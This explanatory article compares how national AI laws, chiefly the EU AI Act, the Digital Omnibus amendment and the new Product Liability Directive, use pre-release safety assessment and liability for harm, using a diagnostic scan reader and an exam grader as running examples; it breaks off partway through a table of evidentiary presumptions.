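# High-impact AI under national laws: safety assessment before release and liability for harm

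## Assessment before release and liability after harm

Doctors use artificial intelligence to read scans, and banks and employers use it to sort applicants. Several countries have passed or drafted laws for AI systems that can seriously affect a person's life, safety or rights. South Korean law and a lapsed Canadian bill use the term high-impact AI, while the texts of the European Union, Vietnam and Brazil use high-risk AI. Each law defines the category in its own way. Two legal instruments recur in these laws, ex-ante assessment and liability. Ex-ante assessment is any check of a system that a law requires or encourages before release or use. Liability is the duty to compensate people whom the system has harmed. The laws differ considerably in how much they rely on each.

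Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic system that marks chest scans as suspicious or clear, and a radiologist sees the mark while reading each scan. The software marks a scan with a tumour as clear, the radiologist accepts the mark, and the patient starts treatment eight months late. The company that developed the software and sells it under its own name is the provider. The hospital, which uses the software in its own work, is the deployer. The patient is an affected person, someone whom a system's output affects whether or not they use the system.

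*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, defines "provider" and "deployer". A company that has someone else develop a system is still the provider if it supplies the system under its own name, even free of charge. A hospital that builds software for its own wards is both provider and deployer, but the radiologist is neither. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), points out in its guidance on medical AI that the deployer is not the same as the "user" in medical-device law, who may be a doctor or a lay person. Article 3 defines 68 terms but mentions "affected persons" without defining them. The patient has no contract with the provider, which matters if the system causes harm.

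### Three kinds of assessment

A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the legal requirements. Under the AI Act, these cover training data, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight, among other things. The provider carries out the assessment, either alone or with a notified body, an outside organisation officially approved to test and certify. Medical-device law determines whether the hospital's software needs a notified body. According to MDCG, devices in class IIa and above do, and this requirement also places the AI in them in the high-risk category. From 2 August 2028, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the same procedure must also cover the AI Act's requirements. Passing is stronger evidence that the system meets the requirements than that it will work in this particular hospital, whose patients may be older than those in the test data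 or whose scanners may differ from those used to produce it.

An impact assessment addresses that local question of how the planned use might affect the people there. The deployer usually writes it, because the deployer knows the setting. The hospital would want to find out whether the software misses more tumours in some groups of patients, whether a radiologist with four minutes per scan can realistically disagree with it, and what a patient can do about a mistake. The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment" from some deployers, such as public authorities and organisations that judge creditworthiness. The 2026 amendment lets them reuse parts of an existing data-protection assessment and requires the Commission's AI Office to draw up a questionnaire. This will save work, but a questionnaire also makes it easier for deployers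 to fill in boxes without studying the setting.

Testing for dangerous capabilities applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many distinct tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Suppose the provider of the scan reader uses such a model, from a large AI developer, to draft the radiologist's reports. The model has no single intended use to assess it against, so testers ask what it could help anyone do, such as attack a computer network or make a pathogen. The developer usually runs the tests, with its own staff or with evaluators it invites. Laws often identify these models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which special safety duties apply. A model that does well on pathogen tests may still omit tumours from the draft reports, so neither this testing nor the conformity assessment of the medical product can replace the other.

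### Fines, compensation and the forms of liability

An authority may impose an administrative fine on a provider that skips a required assessment, even if nobody was harmed. The fine goes to the public purse. Compensation goes to the victim, who generally has to show harm and a link between that harm and the defendant. A company may owe compensation even if it passed every check. Reporting duties are also part of public enforcement. Death or serious harm to health counts as a "serious incident" under Article 3, and a report of one may lead to an investigation, but the report itself does not compensate the victim.

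*Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the two basic rules of compensation. Under fault liability, which American lawyers call negligence, an injurer pays only if they took less care than a court considers due. Shavell describes this as the dominant rule. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm they caused however careful they were, and the law keeps this rule mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. Product liability lies between the two. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, generally without proof of carelessness, but the victim must still prove the defect.

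In the hospital case, the patient might bring a product claim against the provider and a fault claim against the hospital or the doctor. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, an article on Romanian law, gives two examples of fault claims, one against a doctor who relies on an AI recommendation without checking it, and one against a hospital that was negligent in choosing or supervising triage software that underdiagnoses some groups of patients.

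The choice of rule also determines how much a court has to know. Shavell explains that to apply a fault standard well, judges must observe how much care the defendant took and work out how much would have been worthwhile. Under strict liability, once the cause is clear, they need only observe the harm. A fault rule also gives a careful provider no reason to hesitate before selling the system to five hundred more hospitals, because the provider pays nothing for accidents that happen despite its care. Under strict liability, it pays for each of those accidents.

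### Fault, defect and causation in opaque software

A modern diagnostic system computes its answer from a very large number of parameters adjusted during training, and a court can seldom learn from inspecting them why the system reported a particular scan as clear. This makes it harder for a patient to prove each of the points a claim may require.

Fault is hard to establish because it is unclear how much a physician should trust the software. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* discusses a Japanese example in which a physician suspects an abnormality but withdraws the finding after the AI indicates none. Since 2018, Japan's health ministry has treated such software as a tool and left the final diagnosis to the physician, but the article doubts that this is still adequate now that the software has more influence on decisions. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled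 smart caregiver-free ward* reports that a hospital in Shenzhen has written its own rules on responsibility. Clinicians there are responsible for overriding a correct AI recommendation and for skipping the mandatory verification, so they can be at fault for trusting the software too little or too much. Developers are responsible for a "proven algorithmic design flaw", among other failings, but a patient without access to the algorithm would find such a flaw hard to prove.

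A single missed tumour does not establish that a diagnostic product was defective, because no test catches every tumour. The patient has to show that the system misses more than it should, which requires test results, probably the provider's own. The software may also have changed since those tests. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* notes that the algorithm that causes harm often differs from the original, in which case a facility that customised it may share responsibility.

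Log files cannot fully establish causation, such as whether the radiologist would have seen the tumour without the software's mark, or whether treatment eight months earlier would have changed the outcome. Several failures can also combine to cause harm. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, which deals with Chinese hospitals, describes how a developer's biased training data and a hospital's poor validation can affect the same diagnosis, so that product liability and fault liability overlap and each party owes part of the compensation.

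A legislature can ease the burden of proof with a presumption, a rule by which a court accepts a fact, such as a defect or a causal link, unless the other side disproves it. It can also make companies keep evidence from the start. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that they are traceable, and a patient's lawyer could ask for those records first. Litigation by itself will probably clarify little for some time. In the United States, the vast majority of injury suits end in dismissal or settlement (Ball, 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*), so they produce neither findings of fact nor precedents.

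### Why neither instrument is enough alone

Liability might make advance checks unnecessary if courts worked perfectly and every injurer could pay, because a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a strong reason to prevent it. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) is the classic account of why this fails. It compares liability with safety regulation on four counts: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay in full, whether they will be sued, and what each system costs to run.

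The companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the argument in a formula. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *h* the harm, *y* the company's assets and *q* the chance that a victim sues. Society wants the lowest total of care and expected harm, *x + p(x)h*. The company minimises what it expects to pay itself:

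*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

The formula uses min(*h*, *y*), the smaller of the harm and the company's assets, because nobody can collect more than the company has. If *q* is below 1, or *y* is below *h*, the company spends too little on care.

Suppose a precaution costs 2 million and cuts the chance of a 100 million harm from 5% to 1%. Expected harm falls from 5 million to 1 million, so the precaution is worth 4 million to society, twice its cost. Its value to the company can be quite different.

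| Company's situation | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving | Spends the 2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, certain to face suit | 5 million | 1 million | 4 million | Yes |
| Assets of 30 million, certain to face suit | 1.5 million | 0.3 million | 1.2 million | No |
| Can pay in full, 40% chance of suit | 2 million | 0.4 million | 1.6 million | No |

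With these figures, the company needs assets of at least 50 million, or a chance of suit of at least 50%, for the precaution to pay for itself. Courts could in principle make up for lawsuits that are never brought by raising damages. At a 40% chance of suit, they would have to award two and a half times the harm, or 250 million, which a company worth 100 million could not pay.

Both weaknesses are easy to find in AI. Economists call an injurer who cannot pay "judgment-proof", and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies the idea to AI legal services, where many providers are young companies with little money that often also limit their liability by contract. The largest developers could easily pay for a missed tumour, so for them the limit matters only in a catastrophe. The more general problem may be that victims are unlikely to sue. A patient may never learn that software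 had a part in the diagnosis, and a rejected job applicant is even less likely to learn of its role. Market pressure will not reliably make up for weak liability either. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that market forces support liability better in product accidents than in catastrophic accidents of other kinds (Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for a carefully limited insurance mandate). Customers who understand a risk will pay less for the product, but the hospital buys the scan reader, while the patient is harmed if it misses a tumour.

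Regulation avoids these problems by requiring the precaution directly, but in Shavell's model the regulator cannot tell one company's risk from another's and must set a single standard for all. If the example also includes a second company with the same accident probabilities but a possible harm of only 10 million, the precaution prevents just 0.4 million of that company's expected harm and wastes 1.6 million. A regulator who knows only the average harm, 55 million, will require the precaution of both companies, because on average it prevents 2.2 million in expected harm and costs 2 million. Society gains 0.4 million in total. Perfect liability would have gained 2 million, because only the more dangerous company would have bought the precaution. Liability against companies with 30 million in assets would have gained nothing.

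The EU has also had difficulty specifying adequate care. Its 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late. Some harms also appear only in use. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated checks before release cannot reliably anticipate them, and that prevention alone is therefore insufficient.

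Shavell generally recommends using both, with the regulatory standard as a floor. In a worked example from the paper, each party could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best uniform standard is $86.12 of care. If the parties are also liable, have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard drops to $70, because liability leads all but the least dangerous to take more care than the standard requires. With $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of suit, liability is too weak to add anything, so the best standard stays at $86.12. For AI, this means light duties before release are enough only if a country's liability rules work. Where victims can rarely prove their case or collect damages, neither light duties nor liability puts much pressure on the company.

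The model leaves out administrative costs, which favor liability because it incurs none until someone is hurt. It also counts only the total cost of care and harm, regardless of who bears the loss. Shavell defends that emphasis. He argues that the case for liability must rest largely on deterrence because insurance compensates victims more cheaply than lawsuits, which by a number of estimates consume a dollar or more in costs for each dollar that reaches a victim. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* argues for restoring liability's compensatory function as well as its other functions. The disagreement matters to a patient who is harmed by a late diagnosis and has no insurance against it, since deterring the industry does little to help that patient afterward.

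Any law on high-impact AI has to settle, explicitly or by omission, which systems it covers, what a company must do before release, whether anyone outside the company checks that work, and who pays the injured person.

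## European Union: which systems are high-risk and how they are assessed

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with the first three of these matters, and separate liability law deals with most of the fourth. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices at the top level, such as social scoring, and places few or no duties on the many systems at the bottom. High-risk AI is just below the banned practices and carries the most detailed duties. Under an amendment of July 2026, these duties will start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk as part of a regulated product.

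### Two routes into the high-risk class

Under *Article 6* of the AI Act, AI in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, the AI must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts, or a safety component of such a product. Second, that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The hospital's scan reader meets both conditions because it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), only a subset of the AI in regulated products meets both.

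The 2026 amendment tried to make that subset easier to identify. The European Union's legislators wrote that the old definition of a safety component was so unclear that it risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that serves solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance does not qualify. However, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component, whatever its provider intended. For example, software that decides which of six lifts answers a call would not normally qualify, because it shortens waiting times and prevents no accidents. It would qualify if a fault in it could make a lift move with the doors open. When the provider's stated purpose doesn't settle the matter, classification depends on an engineering judgement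 about what happens when the software fails.

An AI system can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and courts and elections. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the list with examples. A system in one of these areas falls under Annex III only if its specific use is listed. In education, the four listed uses are deciding on admission, evaluating what students have learned, assessing which level of education suits them, and detecting cheating in tests, so a university chatbot that explains the admission requirements to applicants is not high-risk.

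Small differences in purpose can determine whether a system is high-risk. A border gate that only compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport chip is verifying identity and is not high-risk. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it becomes a remote biometric identification system, which is high-risk. Software that judges the credit of individuals is also on the high-risk list, but a bank's software for judging companies by their balance sheets is not.

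A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by having a person approve every output, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Splitting the system into parts that look harmless does not work either, because the European Commission treats several modules or AI agents as one system if they together influence a decision about someone. This will matter more as companies use chains of agents to make decisions, with no single agent having a high-risk purpose on its own.

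### The exceptions and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list that do not materially influence decisions. A system needs to meet only one of four conditions. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by year group. It may improve completed human work, for example by checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording. It may detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, provided that it does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. Or it may prepare for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim.

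The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly. Sorting documents no longer counts as procedural if the software ranks them or labels them "useful" or "less useful". Finding legal provisions no longer counts as preparatory if the software also recommends a decision. Article 6(3) is meant to exempt systems that pose no significant risk, but the guidelines do not require the provider to assess the risk itself. A system that meets one condition is exempt even if certain risks remain, and the provider judges whether the system meets it.

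A listed system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the exceptions. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it can be done without predicting or judging anything about them. Software that scores job applicants or borrowers does make such predictions or judgements, so its providers will rarely be able to use the exceptions.

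### Two pieces of school software

Suppose a school buys two programs. One reads students' exam essays and proposes grades. The other runs after teachers have finished marking and flags grades that are unusual compared with a teacher's past grading.

The essay grader is high-risk, even though a teacher confirms each grade. Annex III includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, and the European Commission applies this to any evaluation that counts towards a final grade or qualification. This does not cover a pronunciation trainer whose results never count towards a grade. A learning assistant that gives students feedback throughout the term is high-risk if teachers also use its reports to decide final grades.

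The flagging program falls under the same listed use but can rely on the exception for detecting patterns. In the Commission's example, a teacher who has consistently given high grades for an assignment suddenly gives low ones to a group of students who completed it in the same way. The software flags the change, and a human assessor investigates and may adjust the grades. The software must not work out its own marking criteria from past grades and propose a new grade. The assessor must also reconsider what the teacher considered, rather than simply accept the flag.

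A program can easily lose this exemption by profiling people. Another of the Commission's examples is a program that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions by evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. It is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters, even though it does not profile the applicants. A teacher's grading history is also personal data. A program that only reports that one batch of marks differs from earlier batches is probably exempt. The same code could be used to give each teacher a consistency score for the annual appraisal, but that version probably is not exempt and may also fall under the employment heading of Annex III.

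The provider of the essay grader has to meet all the requirements for high-risk AI, while the provider of the flagging program only has to document before sale why an exception applies, and register the system. If the school later turned the flagging program into a grading tool, the school would become the provider under Article 25. The European Union's amendment requires the original developer to give the school documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access in that case. This requirement does not apply if the developer clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Developers can easily put such a clause in every contract, so schools may not get much help.

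### What the provider must have ready before sale

Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system, and Article 17 sets requirements for the company that provides it. Article 9 requires the provider of the essay grader to identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, reduce them, and test the system against metrics chosen in advance. One risk might be that the grader gives lower marks to students who write in their second language. Article 10 requires training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and checked for bias, so essays from a few selective schools would not be representative enough for a national exam. The provider must also write technical documentation (Article 11) and build in automatic logging (Article 12).

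Article 13 requires that the school receive instructions stating how accurate the grader is and where it is known to fail. Under Article 14, the grader's design must allow a teacher to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override it. Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 adds a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling, incident reporting and internal responsibility.

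The Act sets no minimum figure for accuracy. Unless a technical standard settles the question, the provider decides whether an AI grader that differs from experienced teachers on one essay in ten is good enough. It therefore matters who assesses the system.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment. The assessment relies heavily on harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

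| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as exam grading, hiring and credit scoring | The provider alone |
| Biometric system, with harmonised standards applied in full | The provider alone or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system, with standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body, or the market surveillance authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities |
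| AI in a product under Section A of Annex I, such as the scan reader | Whoever the product law prescribes, often a notified body |

Providers that assess their own systems follow the Act's "internal control" procedure, set out in *Annex VI* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Nobody outside the company sees the documentation unless an authority requests it.

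Under the procedure in *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then continues to monitor the management system. It can also obtain the training and test data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, inspect the trained model. The European Union's 2026 amendment confirms that these powers of access extend to AI in products, so the notified body for the scan reader will be able to use them. Patients get a much stronger check on the scan reader than students get on the essay grader.

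The shortage of standards means more outside assessment for biometric providers and some product manufacturers. A biometric provider without a standard to follow must go to a notified body. In some product sectors, manufacturers may skip the notified body if they apply harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, they may do so only if standards or the Commission's own "common specifications" also cover all the AI requirements. The shortage doesn't change how exam graders are assessed, because their providers assess themselves with or without a standard.

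A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, even if the system continues to learn after release. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly, and a notified body is better placed than the provider to object if the description is too broad. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) also lists a derogation from the assessment for exceptional cases.

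### Registration and the deployer's impact assessment

Providers of Annex III systems must register them in an EU database before sale, and public authorities that use such systems must register too. The public can search most of the database but not the entries for law enforcement, migration and border control. Providers that rely on an Article 6(3) exception must also register. In 2026 the European Union kept this duty but stopped requiring these providers to summarize their reasons on the form or list the member states where the system is on sale. An entry for the flagging program will still show which exception its provider relies on. An authority can demand the full reasoning, but a parent or journalist who suspects a wrong classification will have less information than under the original Act.

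*Article 27* requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private organisations may provide such services. The duty also applies to banks that score individuals' credit and insurers that price life or health cover.

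Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only for systems listed in Annex III, and it excludes those used in critical infrastructure. A public hospital does not need one for its scan reader, because that system is high-risk through the product route. An ordinary private employer that buys hiring software does not need one either, although Annex III covers hiring.

A school that uses the essay grader must describe how it will use the grader, how often and for how long, which groups of students it may affect, and what harm they might suffer. The school must also explain how teachers will supervise the grader and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how students can complain. The school sends the results to the market surveillance authority, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for approval before using the grader. In similar cases the school may rely on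 an earlier assessment, even one by the provider. This saves small schools work, but the provider's assessment will lack the school's local knowledge.

### Incident reports and fines

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is usually due within 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful conduct that harms the collective interests of people in several member states.

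The definition of a serious incident, restated in draft guidance (European Commission, 2025), also includes serious harm to property or the environment and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the essay grader systematically marked down students from one ethnic group, its provider might have to report it, even though nobody was physically hurt. Such a breach will often be harder to notice than an injury, because it shows up only when someone compares many students' results.

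The missed tumour would be reported under medical device law, which has its own reporting system for physical harm. For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights. For incidents covered by Article 73, the provider must investigate and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which also protects evidence that a court may need.

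National authorities impose most fines. Breaches of the main duties of providers and deployers carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. In 2026 the European Union extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fell from €15 million to €3 million. The Act does not set this maximum for breaches of Article 27, so each member state decides what happens to a deployer that skips the fundamental rights assessment.

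### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun. It postponed those duties by 16 months and the duties for AI in products by a year. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disagreements over the product laws in Annex I delayed a deal due in late April.

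The postponement lasts longer for systems that are already on sale. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Legislators specified that one unit on the market by then is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version for years without a conformity assessment. Systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Most software needs frequent updates, which will limit the use of this exemption, but the exemption also gives providers a reason to delay improvements that might count as significant changes.

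The amendment also reduces overlap with product law. It moves machinery to Section B of Annex I, where the AI Act's requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. For products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already protects people equally well. A system that meets the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products will count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements where the two overlap.

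The legislators say none of this lowers the level of protection. Whether they are right depends on rules the Commission still has to write. Machinery law has long covered crushing and cutting hazards, for example, but is less developed on unrepresentative training data.

The Commission's AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Exceptions include regulated products and critical infrastructure. The Office can inspect premises, order access to a system, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. If such a system needs third-party assessment, the Office is responsible for the assessment but must have notified bodies carry it out. The Office will therefore generally supervise a developer that builds an exam grader on its own model, while a national authority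 will supervise a company that builds one on another company's model.

### Standards and guidelines in late 2026

Article 6 required the Commission to publish classification guidelines by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, more than three months late, and the consultation closed in the summer. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), a newsletter article from EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the date for the final version. In September, the Commission's step-by-step classification test for companies still referred to the draft. The guidelines will not be binding, but the law firm Jones Day expects market surveillance authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

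The delay to the harmonised standards is a more serious problem, because they are supposed to turn words such as "appropriate" into requirements that engineers can test. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write them, released a draft standard on quality management for public comment in October 2025 and aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. This delay was one reason for the postponement. The EU's amendment also requires the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI requirements with those of product law.

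The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, a provider will have to decide for itself what Articles 9 to 15 require and defend that reading to an authority. Notified bodies that already assess products may also assess the AI in them for now, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin.

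### Are the duties too heavy, or the checks too weak?

The best-known cost estimates come from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the original proposal. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification could cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. Deployers would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

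In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Mueller (2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and a small company with one high-risk system up to €400,000. Most of the €400,000 was for setting up a quality management system from scratch. Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021) objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* that Mueller had treated the most expensive case as the normal one, although many companies already have such a system. Their paper was published by CEPS, a research institute that had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures.

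Both may be right about different companies. The CEPS study put the cost of a new quality management system at up to €330,000, which a provider has to pay however many customers it has. At that maximum, the cost is €66 per school for a provider that sells to 5,000 schools and €66,000 per school for one that sells to five. A maker of medical devices already has a quality management system, while a start-up selling its first exam grader probably does not. The duties are therefore likely to favour established companies even if the average cost is modest.

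The European Union's legislators conceded in 2026 that the burden was "heavier than expected", but they attributed this to late standards and unprepared authorities rather than to the duties themselves. That reasoning favoured delaying the requirements over weakening them. Legislators also simplified some requirements for smaller companies. These companies may use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and some may meet parts of the quality management requirements in a simplified way.

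The opposite complaint is that providers assess their own systems. In a joint opinion on the 2021 proposal, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor argued that high-risk AI should generally undergo third-party assessment before release. Under the Act as adopted, the provider of an exam-grading system decides whether the system is high-risk, whether an exception applies and whether the system passes, and has a financial interest in all three decisions. Liability will add little pressure to be honest, because students with low grades, like rejected job applicants, will seldom sue.

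Recital 125 of the Act justifies limiting outside assessment, at least at first, on the ground that professional certifiers have their experience in product safety. A certifier who has spent years testing pacemakers may have little to contribute on whether an essay grader is fair. Without standards, an outside assessor would also have no settled criteria to apply. Another justification is that authorities can intervene later. Under Article 80, they can re-examine a classification, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

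The argument about expertise is convincing for the first few years, but it weakens once standards exist and assessors have gained experience. Later intervention depends on authorities having enough staff to investigate systems that nobody has complained about, and several member states were late in setting up any authority. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses without new legislation, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Compulsory self-assessments do not start until December 2027, so before 2029 the Commission will have little evidence of how well they prevent harm.

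## European Union: who pays when an AI system causes harm

The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, so a patient whose tumour the scan reader missed has to rely on other law. The patient may be able to claim under product liability law, which the EU has rewritten to cover software, or under the fault law of their own country. In 2022 the European Commission proposed adapting national fault law to AI, but it later dropped the proposal.

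The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. As first published, it covered only products launched after that date, while the old directive covered only those launched before it, so neither covered products launched on that day. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) closed this gap by including that day in the new directive. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. However, an older product counts as new if it is substantially modified, including through a software update or an AI system's continued learning.

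### Software as a product, and who is liable for it

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. These rules apply whether or not the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk, so a photo app that destroys a family's pictures is covered by the same rules as the scan reader.

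Information is not a product, so someone who follows dangerous advice in an e-book has no product liability claim. The directive doesn't settle whether a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose has malfunctioned as software or conveyed bad information, and courts will probably have to decide. Free and open-source software is also exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects, so the provider of the scan reader is liable if a free image-processing library in it is defective.

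The patient can sue the manufacturer of the product, the manufacturer of a defective component, or both. If the general-purpose model that drafts the radiologist's reports has a defect and leaves out a tumour, the patient may claim the full amount from the model's developer or from the provider of the scan reader. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are also liable. If there is neither, the company that warehouses and ships the product is liable. The representative matters most for cloud software from abroad, which may have no importer and needs no shipping, and the AI Act requires non-EU providers of high-risk systems to appoint one. Distributors are liable only if the victim cannot identify any of these companies and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

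A hospital that only uses the software is not on this list. But if the hospital substantially modifies the scan reader by retraining it on its own images, it becomes the manufacturer of the modified version.

Neither a contract nor national law may cap what a liable company owes the victim. The provider owes the patient the full amount even if the radiologist accepted a wrong mark too quickly, although the patient's own carelessness can reduce the sum. These rules do not help the victim if the company has no money, and the directive does not require companies to carry insurance. Member states may use or create compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but they do not have to.

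### Which harms count

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for work. Member states decide how to calculate compensation and whether to include pain and suffering. The directive also removes the €500 deductible on property damage (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

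The directive does not allow claims for discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss alone. If hiring software rejects an applicant because of age, the applicant may lose a year's salary and still have no product liability claim. An applicant who developed clinical depression as a result could in principle claim for that injury, but would find it hard to prove the cause.

This exclusion matters for high-risk AI because the systems that providers assess themselves, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and exam grading, mostly cause financial loss or unfair treatment. The scan reader, which a notified body must assess, can also injure someone physically. The new directive therefore adds the least protection for the systems with the weakest checks before release. Victims of discrimination or privacy breaches can still use equality law or data-protection law, but the presumptions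 in the Product Liability Directive do not apply to those claims.

### Getting the evidence

The patient still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, its ability to learn after release, and the needs of its users. A warning that the software can miss small tumours does not make an otherwise defective product safe. The release of a more accurate version does not prove that the old one was defective. If a court has found one unit defective, another court may treat units from the same production series as defective without examining them. Copies of one software version are identical, so a single successful claim could help many later patients.

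Under Article 9, the patient must first show that the claim is plausible, perhaps with statements from two radiologists who found the tumour on the original scan. The court must then require the provider to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as test results for this type of scanner. The provider may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can order it to present them in an understandable form. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. To protect trade secrets, the court can restrict access to documents and hearings or allow only redacted copies.

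The disclosure duty will considerably change lawsuits in countries where the parties have had little access to each other's files. Belgium's government acknowledges that the duty goes beyond the country's existing procedure, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey of the member states, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). However, the directive regulates disclosure only between the parties, so if the patient sues only the provider and the hospital keeps the log files, national rules determine whether the patient can obtain them.

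### When courts presume a defect or a causal link

Article 10 contains five presumptions, all of which the provider can rebut.

| What the patient establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The provider did not disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires | Defect |
| The software breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm | Defect |
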